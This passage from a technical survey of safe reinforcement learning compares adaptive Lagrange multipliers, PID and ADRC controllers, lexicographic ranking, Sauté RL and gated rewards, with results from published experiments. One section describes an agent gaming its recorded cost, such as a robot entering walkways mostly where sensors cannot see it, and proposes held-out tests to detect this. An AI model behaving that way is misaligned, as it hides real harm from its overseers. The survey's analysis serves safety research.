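Gradient-ratio scaling also changes what a fixed λ means. At a smooth optimum, the two terms of the update must cancel. Because the ratio makes the two gradients the same size, they cancel only if their weights, 1 − u and u, are equal, which means λ = 1. With exact gradients, a smaller λ would keep pushing the agent towards more reward, and a larger λ towards less cost. Real gradient estimates are noisy, so other values of λ can still give intermediate results, but they don't set how much reward the agent loses per unit of cost, as the car's fine does.

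### A comparison on eight tasks

Spoor and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of fixed and adaptive weights, in a paper revised in March 2026. They first tested 25 fixed weights on eight tasks in a 2,000-run sweep. They then compared the best fixed weights with the basic rule and a PID controller, using two cost limits per task and ten runs for each combination. The sweep and the comparison together took 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

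In the first four tasks, a small robot moves around a plane and must avoid certain objects or areas. In the others, a robot must move forward as quickly as possible without breaking a speed limit. The table gives the average cost over the last 5% of training, and an asterisk marks a cost above the limit.

| Task | Cost limit | Best fixed weight | Basic rule | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 4.1 |
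| Circle | 25 | 4.8 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| Goal | 10 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 27.5* |
| Goal | 25 | 25.5* | 25.5* | 30.8* |
| Button | 10 | 11.4* | 7.8 | 15.6* |
| Button | 25 | 14.1 | 26.7* | 24.9 |
| Push | 10 | 11.9* | 8.9 | 10.7* |
| Push | 25 | 28.1* | 25.4* | 20.4 |
| Hopper | 25 | 6.3 | 24.5 | 26.6* |
| Hopper | 400 | 428.9* | 357.8 | 347.5 |
| Walker | 25 | 3.0 | 22.6 | 29.8* |
| Walker | 400 | 410.2* | 381.7 | 417.8* |
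| Half-cheetah | 25 | 4.8 | 22.3 | 16.8 |
| Half-cheetah | 400 | 283.8 | 315.4 | 387.0 |
| Ant | 25 | 0.5 | 27.8* | 18.6 |
| Ant | 400 | 506.3* | 323.5 | 376.7 |

The average cost exceeded the limit in 7 of the 16 cases with the fixed weight, 4 with the basic rule and 7 with PID. The basic rule also kept costs closest to the limit, at between 78% and 111% of it. Costs ranged from 2% to 127% of the limit with the fixed weight and from 41% to 275% with PID.

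Among the methods that met the limit, the basic rule earned the highest return in seven cases, PID in six and the fixed weight in two. In the remaining case, no method met the limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best, and that the ranking can change with the cost limit even on the same task.

The comparison favors fixed weights because the researchers picked each weight after a sweep of 250 runs on the same task, more than most designers could run. However, the experiment did not test ordinary fixed weights, because every run used gradient-ratio scaling, which changed the effective penalty during training even when λ stayed the same. An ordinary fixed weight would not have had this help if the scale of the reward had changed.

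PID was tested at only one setting, with K_P and K_I at 0.0001 and no derivative term. Spoor and colleagues describe this as the most common configuration in practice, but it adjusts λ very slowly. If the cost exceeds the limit by 5, the integral term needs 2,000 updates to raise λ by 1, and at one update per 20,000 steps a run has only 1,750. In Goal, the cost with PID was 27.5 under a limit of 10 and 30.8 under a limit of 25, so the limit seemed to have little effect. Stooke and colleagues used K_P values between 0.1 and 1. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a well-tuned PID controller can do.

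Individual runs can exceed the limit even when the average does not, so Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. The table covers only the end of training and does not show how many violations each method caused earlier.

### Newer controllers

Researchers have since proposed several replacements for PID. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use active disturbance rejection control. This method treats everything that affects the cost, including noise and changes in the policy, as a single disturbance. The program estimates the disturbance from the cost and its rate of change, and adjusts λ to cancel it.

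The method also replaces the fixed limit with a moving target that starts at the agent's current cost and slides down to the limit. If the cost starts at C₀ and is not changing, the target at time t is

d + (C₀ − d)(1 + ct)e^(−ct),

where c sets the speed. With C₀ = 65, d = 25 and c = 0.1, the target is still 54 after 10 units of time and 41 after 20. This prevents a sudden jump in λ at the start, but it does so by tolerating early violations.

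The update is a PID rule applied to the gap between the cost and the moving target, with an extra term for the target's acceleration. The main additions are the target and a formula that sets the controller's gains partly from measurements made during training.

The table shows the share of training during which the cost exceeded the limit in two tasks, for four underlying training methods.

| Task | Training method | Basic rule | PID | ADRC |
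|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush | PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| CarPush | TRPO | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| CarPush | DDPG | 66% | 52% | 47% |
| CarPush | TD3 | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| RacecarGoal | PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| RacecarGoal | TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| RacecarGoal | DDPG | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| RacecarGoal | TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |

ADRC had the fewest violations in every row, with between 3% (TD3 in RacecarGoal) and 42% (TD3 in CarPush) fewer than PID. The abstract's figure of up to 74% fewer violations matches the best of three settings for one gain. In that test, the violation rate was 70% at a gain of 1, 33% at 0.1 and 20% at 0.01, so the method still needs tuning. Without the moving target, the rate at a gain of 0.1 rose from 33% to 65%.

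Another weakness of a single multiplier is that it applies the same penalty everywhere, so a car gives safety the same weight on an empty road as beside a school. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a neural network that outputs a separate weight for each situation.

Such networks tend to oscillate even more than a single multiplier does. Raising the weight near an obstacle also raises it in similar but safe places, and when the policy stops visiting a hazard, the network may forget the penalty there. The researchers add a quadratic penalty, which responds immediately to a violation. They also change how the network learns. For each situation x, the program computes the target

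max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)),

where F(x) is the predicted future cost from x and ρ is the strength of the quadratic penalty. It then fits the network to these targets, just as one would fit a curve to data.

In eight simulated tasks, with five runs each, this method had the best overall combination of return and cost. An earlier multiplier network swung widely in the same tasks, while a PID controller was steadier but often earned less. With the new method, the weights around obstacles also grew with the robot's speed, which makes sense because a faster robot needs more room to brake. The proof that training converges assumes that return and cost have a particular curved shape as functions of the policy, which neural networks do not guarantee.

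In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) add a second multiplier, μ, that never falls, to try to break the cycle in which the first relaxes as soon as the policy is safe. During each policy update, the program tries small random changes to the agent's proposed action to find one with a lower predicted cost. If it finds one, it pulls the policy towards that action with strength μ, and μ increases. If the proposed action is already safe, the pull disappears but μ keeps its value, so the pull resumes at that strength when the policy next proposes an unsafe action.

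The researchers tested two versions of SGPC on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25, using 500 test episodes per task. Both versions kept the average cost within the limit in all eight tasks. With one underlying training method, the basic rule exceeded the limit in four tasks and PID in three. With the other method, the basic rule exceeded it in three tasks and PID in two. SGPC also met limits of 15 and 5 on four of the tasks. The gain in safety did not generally reduce task reward. One version earned more than its counterpart with the basic rule in five of the eight tasks.

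Individual episodes could still be unsafe. In one navigation task, the average cost was 12.6 with a standard deviation of 16.7. If every episode had cost between 0 and the limit of 25, the standard deviation could have been at most √(12.6 × 12.4), or 12.5, so some episodes must have exceeded the limit.

### Limits that the agent cannot meet

If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps growing. Suppose the lowest possible cost is 30 and the limit is 25. With a step size of 0.035, λ rises by at least 0.175 per update and passes 300 within 1,750 updates. After division by 1 + λ, the task reward then counts for about 0.3% of the objective, so the agent has almost no reason to do its task. Theoretical guarantees exclude this case by assuming Slater's condition, which *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) describes as standard. The condition fails when the limit is zero, and λ can then never decrease under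 the basic rule.

A limit can also be out of reach only early in training. If the agent's cost exceeds a limit of 25 by 50 for the first 100 updates, λ rises by 175. Even at zero cost, λ can fall by at most 0.875 per update, so it takes at least 200 updates to come back down, and during that time the agent is far more cautious than it needs to be.

Designers can reduce the risk by first training an agent on the cost alone to estimate roughly the lowest limit it can meet. The moving target in ADRC helps when a limit is only temporarily out of reach. For imitation learning, where a program learns from demonstrations, *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) develops a method for constraints that may be impossible to satisfy.

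The most common remedy is a cap on λ. OmniSafe (2023), the library that Spoor and colleagues used, offers an optional cap, which they set to 100 for PID. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also caps its multipliers. But once λ reaches its cap, it is a fixed weight again. If the required weight is 40 and the task reward triples, the required weight rises to 120, and a cap of 100 leaves the penalty too small. A designer who uses a cap should therefore log λ and treat reaching the cap as a warning. With gradient-ratio scaling, λ is less likely to reach the cap because it does not have to grow with the scale of the reward.

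### Noisy, late and averaged costs

If a program updates λ every 20,000 steps and each episode lasts 1,000 steps, each update uses only 20 episodes. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 20, the average has a standard error of about 4.5. The proportional and derivative terms pass this noise directly to λ. Stooke and colleagues therefore smooth both terms, but smoothing causes delay. In the setting that Spoor and colleagues used, each new measurement counts for 5% of the smoothed value, so the smoothed value takes about 14 updates to reflect half of a sudden change.

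Updating λ from a network's cost predictions avoids waiting for complete episodes but brings back the problem of bias. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a method, CAL, that calibrates these predictions. Yifan Liu and colleagues correct theirs by comparing the average prediction with the average cost of recent episodes. They caution that this correction is rough, because the two averages cover different situations and time spans.

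Even an accurate average can hide rare disasters. OmniSafe's program updates λ from the mean episode cost alone. Suppose 99 episodes in 100 have zero cost and one has a cost of 1,000. The mean is 10, well within a limit of 25. About 82% of batches of 20 episodes contain no disaster, and λ falls by up to 0.875 after each of them. A batch with one disaster has a mean cost of 50, which raises λ by 0.875. Over time λ falls to zero, and the agent loses its incentive to prevent the disasters.

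A separate weight for each situation helps if the danger is recognisable beforehand. Another approach is to limit the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes instead of all episodes. In the example, the worst 1% average 1,000, so λ would rise. This approach needs much more data, because the worst 5% of a batch of 20 episodes is a single episode.

### Settings that designers still choose by hand

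An adaptive multiplier requires choosing a starting value and a step size instead of a weight. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that the agent may earn little reward if either is too large and may violate the limit if either is too small. PID has three gains to set instead of one step size, a drawback that *CSPO* (2026) also notes. According to *LOCU* (2026), the gradients of multiple constraints can cancel or reinforce one another, and performance becomes increasingly sensitive to the multipliers' starting values as constraints are added.

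These choices are still easier than choosing λ itself, because a poor step size only delays reaching the right weight, while a poor fixed weight is never corrected. Gradient-ratio scaling makes them easier still, since 1 becomes a natural starting value and the same settings can work for rewards of different sizes.

For language models, it is sometimes possible to do without a step size. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy for a given λ has an exact formula, the same one as before with r − λc in place of r. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* uses this to find λ by minimising a function of one variable,

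g(λ) = β log E[exp((r − λc)/β)] + λd,

where the average E is over the reference model's answers. The slope of g at λ is d minus the average cost of the best policy for that λ. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the cost equals the limit. If the minimum is at λ = 0, the policy meets the limit without a penalty. The calculation requires no gradual updates and therefore has no oscillations, but it depends on reward and cost models that remain accurate for the answers the new policy favours. Robots that learn by trial and error have no such formula.

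### When measured cost and real harm diverge

An adaptive multiplier, λ, controls the measured amount of unsafe behaviour. If an agent finds a way to reduce that measurement without becoming safer, λ falls, which also lowers the penalty for all other unsafe behaviour.

Suppose the warehouse robot from the earlier log has a limit of one walkway entry per episode and learns to enter mostly where no sensor can detect it. If the sensors miss a share h of the entries, the multiplier holds the recorded entries at the limit d, so the actual number is d/(1 − h). With 80% of entries hidden, the robot makes five per episode while the log shows one. A fixed weight would also leave hidden entries unpunished, but the penalty for each recorded entry would stay the same. The adaptive rule would lower that penalty whenever the recorded number fell below the limit.

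SGPC has a mild form of this gap. The program updates λ using the predicted cost of the corrected action, but the robot carries out the original action. Suppose the cost limit is 25. If the corrected actions have a predicted cost of 20 and the original ones have a real cost of 30, λ falls even though the robot is violating the limit. The final tests measured the actions the robot actually took, and their low costs suggest that this mismatch did little damage.

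The robot experiments with multiplier rules described here measured harm only by the cost their designers had defined, so they can't show how often agents exploit differences between that cost and actual harm. Safe RLHF is more informative because people judged the final answers independently of the cost model. They found far fewer harmful answers than before training, so in that case the model had not merely learnt to satisfy its cost model.

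The best protection is again a set of safety tests kept out of training. If the recorded cost falls but the number of failed tests does not, the agent is probably exploiting the measurement. Logging λ can also help detect this. When a task becomes more rewarding, λ should usually rise, so if it falls while the return grows, either the agent has found a safer way to work or the recorded cost no longer reflects its behavior.

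Designers can also set a minimum for λ, so that a low recorded cost never removes the penalty. This limits the damage from faulty measurements but makes an agent that really has become safe somewhat too cautious. Designers who use a learned cost model can retrain it between rounds, as Dai and colleagues did, and check each time that the cost limit still suits the scale of its outputs.

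## Ranking safety above the task instead of weighting it

An adaptive multiplier still trades safety against task reward, at a rate that changes during training. Lexicographic ordering compares policies on safety first and uses task reward only to choose among policies that are equally safe, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letters only when the first letters match. No increase in task reward can make up for lower safety. The hard part is deciding when two policies count as equally safe, because two measurements of safety are almost never identical.

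### Strict, slack-based and thresholded ordering

Let S(π) be the safety of a policy π, for example the share of its episodes without a violation, and let J_R(π) be its expected task return, as before.

- Strict ordering prefers the policy with the higher S, and compares J_R only if the two values of S are equal.
- Slack-based ordering accepts every policy with S(π) ≥ S_max − ε, where S_max is the highest attainable safety and ε is the slack. It then picks the accepted policy with the highest J_R.
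- Thresholded ordering replaces S(π) with min(S(π), τ) and then applies strict ordering, so safety beyond the threshold τ earns no further credit.

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) uses travel times to explain the difference between a slack and a threshold. A slack is like asking to take at most 20% longer than the fastest possible journey, and a threshold is like asking to arrive within 30 minutes.

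If some policy reaches the threshold, thresholded ordering gives the same answer as the constrained problem. If none does, it picks the safest policy available, whereas an adaptive multiplier would grow without bound. A slack also sets a cost limit, but relative to the lowest cost the agent can achieve, so the designer doesn't need to know in advance how safe the agent can be.

Scaling the task reward changes none of the three orderings. If the designer multiplies every task reward by k > 0, the same policies pass the safety comparison, because it uses only S. The order among those policies also stays the same, because kJ_R(π) > kJ_R(π′) exactly when J_R(π) > J_R(π′).

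To compare this with a fixed penalty, suppose an agent can choose among four policies. Policy A is safe in 99.0% of episodes and earns a task return of 1, B is safe in 98.9% and earns 10, C is safe in 98.1% and earns 12, and D is safe in 50.0% and earns 30. Each unsafe episode contains one violation.

| Rule | Choice | Choice after all task rewards triple |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 100 per violation | C | D |
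| Strict ordering | A | A |
| Slack of 0.01 | C | C |
| Threshold of 0.985 | B | B |

The penalty and the slack select the same policy at first. When the rewards triple, policy D scores 90 − 50 = 40 under the penalty and overtakes C, which scores 36 − 1.9 = 34.1. Under the slack, D remains excluded however large its reward, because its safety is below 0.980.

Often no finite penalty weight can reproduce strict ordering. The earlier example return curve, R*(d) = 100 + 20√d, has slope 10/√d, which grows without bound as the cost limit d approaches zero. Strict ordering requires zero cost in this example, so every finite weight would be too small.

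### Measurement noise and the size of the slack

Under strict ordering, A ranks above B because of a 0.001 difference in safety, although B earns ten times as much. Suppose each safety estimate has a standard error of 0.005, about what 400 test episodes would give. The difference then has a standard error of about 0.007. Even if A really is safer by 0.001, B would appear safer in about 44% of repeated tests, so the choice depends largely on noise. To reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.0005, half the difference itself, the designer would need about 80,000 test episodes for each policy.

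With a slack of 0.01, A and B count as equally safe, so B ranks higher because it does better on the task. The designer still sets the slack by hand, like a penalty weight, but the slack is in units of safety, so growth in the task reward cannot make it too small.

However, the agent will tend to use up its slack. With C available, the agent picks it for its return of 12, and the share of unsafe episodes nearly doubles, from 1% to 1.9%. Also, if a program tests many policies whose true safety is about 0.975, noise will lift some scores above 0.980, so that those policies seem to fall within the slack, and the program will pick the most rewarding of them. The designer should test the chosen policy again on new episodes.

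A fixed slack can become stricter or looser if the scale of the safety score changes. If a developer retrains a cost model and its scores double, a slack of 0.01 becomes half as large relative to the scores. A slack set as a percentage of the best score avoids this, but it is zero when the best score is zero.

### How an agent learns a ranking

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents two families of training methods for ranked objectives. The action-value family learns one function for each objective. With safety ranked above the task, Q₁(s, a) predicts future safety after action a in situation s, and Q₂(s, a) predicts the future task return. The program keeps only the actions whose Q₁ is within a small slack δ of the best, then chooses the one with the highest Q₂. It occasionally takes a random action to explore.

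The same filter applies during learning. Ordinary Q-learning updates an action's value using the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Here, the update for Q₂ chooses the best next action only from those that pass the filter, so Q₂ excludes returns that only an unsafe action could bring.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the best policy under strict ordering if

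- the numbers of situations and actions are finite and the rewards are bounded,
- future rewards are discounted or every episode ends,
- the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, with suitably shrinking learning rates, and
- δ is positive but smaller than the difference in value between any two actions.

Nobody can know the smallest difference in advance. Taken literally, the last condition also rules out exact ties, the only cases where the task could matter, so it presumably means the smallest nonzero difference.

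For a larger δ, they prove only that the policy's total safety return falls short of the best by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100 times δ, so a slack of 0.01 at every decision could reduce the total safety return by as much as 1. To guarantee a total shortfall of at most 0.01, the slack at each decision would have to be 0.0001.

### The multiplier inside the policy-gradient version

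The other family adjusts the policy network directly, and it does use Lagrange multipliers. Let K₁ be the safety objective and K₂ the task objective. The program trains on K₁ until it stops improving, and records the level it reached, k₁. It then maximises K₂ subject to K₁ ≥ k₁ − τ, where τ is now a small tolerance that shrinks over time. To do this it uses

λ ← max(0, λ + η(k₁ − τ − K₁)),

which is the basic rule for an adaptive multiplier, with a shortfall in safety in place of excess cost. The difference is that the limit comes from training and not from the designer.

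In practice, the program works on both objectives at once, with a larger step size β₁ for safety and a smaller one, β₂, for the task. Each update moves the network in the direction

(β₁ + λβ₂)∇K₁ + β₂∇K₂.

Dividing by β₂ gives safety a weight of β₁/β₂ + λ relative to the task. The convergence proof requires β₂/β₁ to approach zero, so this weight eventually exceeds any fixed number. The policy-gradient version therefore still weights safety against the task, but the weight grows on a schedule and responds to violations.

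Ranking safety above the task defines the agent's objective, but neither version of the method guarantees safety during training, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. In the version that uses λ, if the task reward suddenly triples in the middle of a run, the current weight may be too small, and safety can fall until λ increases enough. The action-value version avoids this delay because its safety filter doesn't use the task return.

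The policy-gradient version has the same guarantee as the underlying training method has for a single objective. With A2C, a standard method, it is guaranteed to converge to a policy that is the best among similar ones. With PPO, it is guaranteed to converge close to the best policy overall, under strong assumptions about very wide two-layer networks.

### Comparison with constrained methods

Skalse and colleagues compared their methods with three constrained ones, including the adaptive multiplier of Tessler and colleagues, in three simulated tasks with ten runs each. In a pole-balancing task where the cart had to stay inside a safe region, all but one of the constrained methods learnt fairly safe policies. Skalse and colleagues' action-value version earned the most reward of the safe methods, roughly as much as agents trained without any constraint. Their two policy-gradient versions reduced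 cost further but earned less reward.

The second task was a grid with unsafe squares, where one move in ten went in a random direction. The action-value agent was the safest but earned no reward, possibly because every route to the goal carried some risk. The slack was 5% of the best predicted value, which is almost nothing when the safest action has almost no expected cost. The policy-gradient versions were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned the most reward.

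In the third task, a car had to cross a busy intersection. The cars trained with each method collided about as often as one driven at random, although several learnt to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the agent pursues its second objective when the first is too difficult. A designer worried about collisions may disagree, because an agent that ranks safety first can still do its task unsafely if training fails to make it safer.

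These comparisons are rough because the methods had different goals. The multiplier method of Tessler and colleagues had cost limits of 10, 5 and 1 in the three tasks, whereas the lexicographic methods were designed to minimise cost. The task reward also kept the same scale, so the experiments did not test the main theoretical advantage of a ranking.

### Why thresholds confuse Q-learning

Slack-based methods with a very small δ stay close to strict ordering. A designer who wants the agent to have more freedom to pursue the task may prefer a threshold, but Tercan and Prabhu show that common ways of adding one to Q-learning can fail badly. Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. This works only if the best way to continue doesn't depend on how the agent reached its current situation,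 but with a threshold on the total, it does.

Suppose a designer accepts a total penalty of up to 5, and the shortest route crosses two bad tiles that each carry a penalty of 5. Before the first tile, the agent predicts a penalty of 5, because it could still walk around the second one. That is acceptable, so it crosses. At the second tile it again predicts a penalty of 5, finds this acceptable and crosses, for a total of 10. The prediction covers only future penalties, so the agent ignores the 5 it has already received. Tercan and Prabhu credit Vamplew and colleagues with discovering this kind of failure in earlier work.

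In another case, the first objective is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid bad tiles on the way. The agent earns a reward only at the goal, and discounting makes that reward worth less the further away the agent is. If the threshold for the first objective equals the full reward, only the last step meets it. Everywhere else, the agent tries to raise its value on the first objective and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold as long as the goal remains reachable, so the agent never has a reason to go to the goal.

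Allowing slack at each step can cause similar trouble. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. Two steps from the goal, moving closer is worth 0.9 and moving away is worth 0.729, so a slack of 0.2 makes moving away acceptable. One step further out, the values are 0.81 and 0.656, so moving away is also acceptable there. The agent can put off reaching the goal forever because each move away loses less than 0.2.

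### Projecting the task gradient

Tercan and Prabhu's own method adjusts the policy network directly and uses no multiplier. At each update, it finds the most important objective that is still below its threshold and computes the gradient for that objective. If following this gradient would harm a more important objective, the method rotates the gradient just far enough to avoid the harm.

Suppose the safety gradient is (1, 0) and the task gradient is (−1, 1), so following the task gradient would reduce safety. Removing the component that opposes the safety gradient leaves (0, 1). If the task reward triples, the task gradient becomes (−3, 3) and the result is (0, 3), which points in the same direction. A larger task reward therefore cannot make the update reduce safety, although it could with a fixed penalty.

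It does make the update three times as long, though, and the direction (0, 1) keeps safety constant only for tiny steps. If safety is already at a peak along that direction, any larger step reduces it. The method therefore has a setting Δ that turns the update a few degrees further towards greater safety. If no direction satisfies all the more important objectives, the program makes no update. Tercan and Prabhu prove that small enough steps never reduce a more important objective if the objectives are smooth and curve downwards everywhere, which is not generally true of neural networks.

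The results were uneven. In a maze, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of test episodes when avoiding bad tiles was ranked first, but only 4 of 10 did when reaching the goal was ranked first. In a larger test with six objectives, the method worked with a suitable Δ, while thresholded Q-learning and the version with Δ = 0 failed. The experiments used REINFORCE, an early training method with very noisy gradients, and the researchers expect newer methods to do better. They did not compare their method with an adaptive multiplier.

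### Adding the remaining budget to the observation

The agent that crosses two bad tiles fails because it has no record of what it has spent. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, supply that record. They add a number z to everything the agent observes. It starts each episode at 1 and falls with every cost:

z ← z − cost/d,

where d is now the budget for a single episode. As long as z is at least zero, the agent receives its normal task reward. Once z is negative, it receives a fixed bad score n at every step.

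In theory, the reward n for overspending the safety budget is infinitely bad, so no task return can compensate for overspending. Because the agent can see its remaining budget z, ordinary Q-learning works again, and the designer can use the same trained agent with different budgets by changing the starting value of z. The limit also applies to each episode separately, whereas a multiplier controls only the average across episodes.

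The table shows training results for a simulated car that had to reach a goal near an unsafe region. The budget was about 20, roughly the average cost without any constraint.

| Method | Task return | Mean cost | 99th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 68 |
| Basic multiplier rule | 2.91 | 16.65 | 64 |
| PID | 2.91 | 13.72 | 83 |
| Limit on the worst 1% of episodes | 2.72 | 1.02 | 39 |
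| Sauté RL | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 |

Sauté RL reduced the mean cost from PID's 13.72 to 0.22 and lowered task return by about 3%. PID kept its mean cost within the limit, but at least one episode in 100 cost 83 or more, about four times the budget. If 99% of Sauté RL's episodes had zero cost, the other 1% must have averaged at least 22 to produce a mean of 0.22, so some of them also exceeded the budget.

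Computers cannot train on an infinitely bad score, so the designer has to choose a finite n, which is again a fixed penalty. If the task reward grows enough, the agent can score higher with a risky plan that sometimes exceeds the budget. Sootla and colleagues varied n from 0 to 100,000 in a task with two linked pendulums. At every value they reported, at least 95% of episodes stayed within the budget. The number of episodes over budget fell as n rose to 100 but increased again at 10,000 and above, which they attribute to numerical problems. The agent was thus not very sensitive to n, but the task reward did not grow in that experiment.

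### Removing unsafe actions from the choice

Another way to avoid a finite penalty is to keep the agent from choosing unsafe actions at all. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, first train an agent only to be safe. Its safety values show which actions are within a slack of the best in each situation, and the program gives these actions c = 1 and all others c = 0. It then trains the agent on the task using

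Q(s, a) = ln c(s, a) + Q₂(s, a).

A permitted action keeps its task value because ln 1 = 0. For any other action, ln 0 counts as minus infinity, so the agent never chooses it, however large its task reward. Rietz and colleagues point out that just adding the safety and task values would not work, because large enough task rewards would still outweigh safety.

Skalse and colleagues' action-value methods also filter actions, but they must compare every available action, which is impossible when a robot can turn a joint by any angle. Rietz and colleagues instead sample actions from the safe policy, most of which are permitted, and discard those that aren't.

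In a test of the method, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting an arch-shaped obstacle. When separately trained safety and task values were combined without further training, the agent never hit the obstacle but sometimes got stuck beneath it. Further training taught it to go around. Several rival methods, including a version of this one with a finite penalty in place of the ban, had also learnt to avoid the obstacle before starting the task, but only the method with the ban stayed free of collisions while learning the task. Its agent earned less task reward than some of its rivals, which took short cuts through the obstacle.

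The ban depends on accurate safety values. If the task leads the agent into situations it rarely saw during safety training, these values may be wrong and the ban may fail to exclude a harmful action. The designer must also choose the slack carefully, since it is set by hand on the scale of the learned values, which can be hard to interpret. Rietz and colleagues suggest examining these values in a few important situations and choosing a slack that excludes unwanted actions.

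### What a ranking assumes about preferences

These methods use minus infinity for a reason decision theorists have known since the 1950s. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if someone's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, the person acts as if they assign each outcome a single number and choose the gamble with the highest average. The axioms are completeness (any two gambles can be compared), transitivity, independence (mixing both gambles with the same third one does not change their order) and continuity.

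Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) explain in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that a strict ranking violates the continuity axiom. Suppose a driver prefers arriving early to arriving on time, and arriving on time to a fatal crash. Continuity requires some probability of a crash, perhaps one in a billion, at which taking that risk to arrive early is exactly as good as arriving on time for certain. Under a strict ranking no such probability exists, because any extra risk of a crash is worse than being late.

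Shakerinava and colleagues build on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that a list of numbers, compared in order of priority, can represent any preferences that satisfy the other three axioms. They add an axiom called Safety First, which says that any gamble with a chance of one particular outcome is worse than every gamble without it. Two numbers are then enough: the probability of avoiding that outcome, followed by the expected task utility.

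The theorem also shows that replacing the task utility R with kR + cS, where S is the safety utility, k is positive and c is any number, leaves a strict ordering unchanged. Increasing the task reward by any factor or adding a safety penalty to it therefore has no effect, because R matters only when comparing policies with the same S. If the ordering allows some slack in safety, adding the penalty can change which policy is chosen, because the accepted policies may differ in safety.

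Giving up continuity has a serious drawback when nothing is completely safe. An agent with a strict ranking would accept any delay to reduce the risk of a crash from 1 in a billion to 0.9 in a billion. Since almost every action affects some risk slightly, the task might never influence its choices. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking suits only objectives that nobody would trade against each other, and that such cases may be uncommon.

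Slacks and thresholds make a ranking usable but break other axioms. Suppose someone compares policies in pairs, treats safety differences of up to 0.01 as ties, and breaks ties by return. A policy with safety 0.982 and return 2 beats one with safety 0.990 and return 1, and a policy with safety 0.974 and return 3 beats the one with 0.982. But the policy with 0.990 beats the one with 0.974, so the preferences form a cycle. Measuring the slack from the safest policy avoids the cycle, but the choice then depends on which other policies are available. If the agent discovers a policy with safety 0.995, the policy with 0.982 is no longer acceptable.

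A safety threshold violates the independence axiom. With a threshold of 0.98, a policy with safety 0.99 and return 0 ranks above one with safety 0.97 and return 10. Mixing each equally with a perfectly safe policy that earns nothing raises their safety to 0.995 and 0.985. Both mixtures pass the threshold, so the ranking reverses because the second has the higher return.

Shakerinava and colleagues show that constrained problems also violate independence, which helps explain why solving them sometimes requires random choices, as with the car whose designer tolerates one collision per episode. Under a strict ranking, some policy without random choices is best from every starting point. The proof assumes that the agent discounts both numbers, but their model with a single unsafe outcome does not discount the probability of safety, so the result does not directly cover that model.

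### Paying for the task only if a safety check passes

A gated reward seems to be the simplest way to put safety first. A program checks each episode or answer, gives the normal task reward if the check passes, and gives zero otherwise. If an agent can choose between an outcome that is certainly safe and one that is certainly unsafe, the safe one gets more reward as long as its task reward is positive, however well the unsafe one does the task.

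When outcomes are uncertain, a gate can still trade a large amount of safety for reward. If a policy is safe with probability p and earns R when the check passes and nothing otherwise, its average reward is pR. Of the four earlier policies, A averages 0.99, B 9.89, C 11.8 and D 15, so the gate selects D, which is unsafe in half of its episodes. Tripling every reward would not change this choice, so a gate protects against changes of scale as well as a ranking does. But it doesn't stop an agent from adopting a newly discovered risky policy with a much higher return, because doubling R makes up for halving p.

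A gate can also rank unsafe answers above safe ones when task rewards are negative. In the earlier group of four answers, a good answer earned 10 and a poor one −10. If unsafe answers earn 0, both unsafe answers score higher than the poor but safe one. Raising all task rewards by 10 makes the poor but safe answer tie with them, but a tie is still not good enough if that answer is a refusal of a dangerous request. The developer has to add a bonus for passing the check.

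If a safety check misses 5% of unsafe answers, an unsafe answer still earns 5% of its task reward on average, so it has a higher average reward than a safe answer if its task reward is more than 20 times as high. Balogh (2026) studies gates of this kind in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, using a small simulated world where an agent can work on its own task or bring water to someone who is thirsty. The gate multiplies the value of a harmful action by a factor g between 0 and 1. Lowering g raises the reward needed to make harm worthwhile, but a large enough reward still does so. The one-off reward must exceed 36 when g = 0.5, 3,391 when g = 0.01, and about 34 million when g = 0.000001.

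Balogh's alternative is a veto on individual actions. The agent may choose only actions with an acceptability score of at least 0.5, or the most acceptable ones if none reaches 0.5. No task reward can override this, and agents with the veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. However, the score must account for later harm as well as immediate harm. For example, when the water is poisoned and the agent has two steps left to help, spending one step on its own task harms nobody immediately but leaves too little time to replace the water. A check on immediate harm would allow that step. The guarantee also assumes that the agent has a correct model of what its actions lead to, which is realistic only in a small world.

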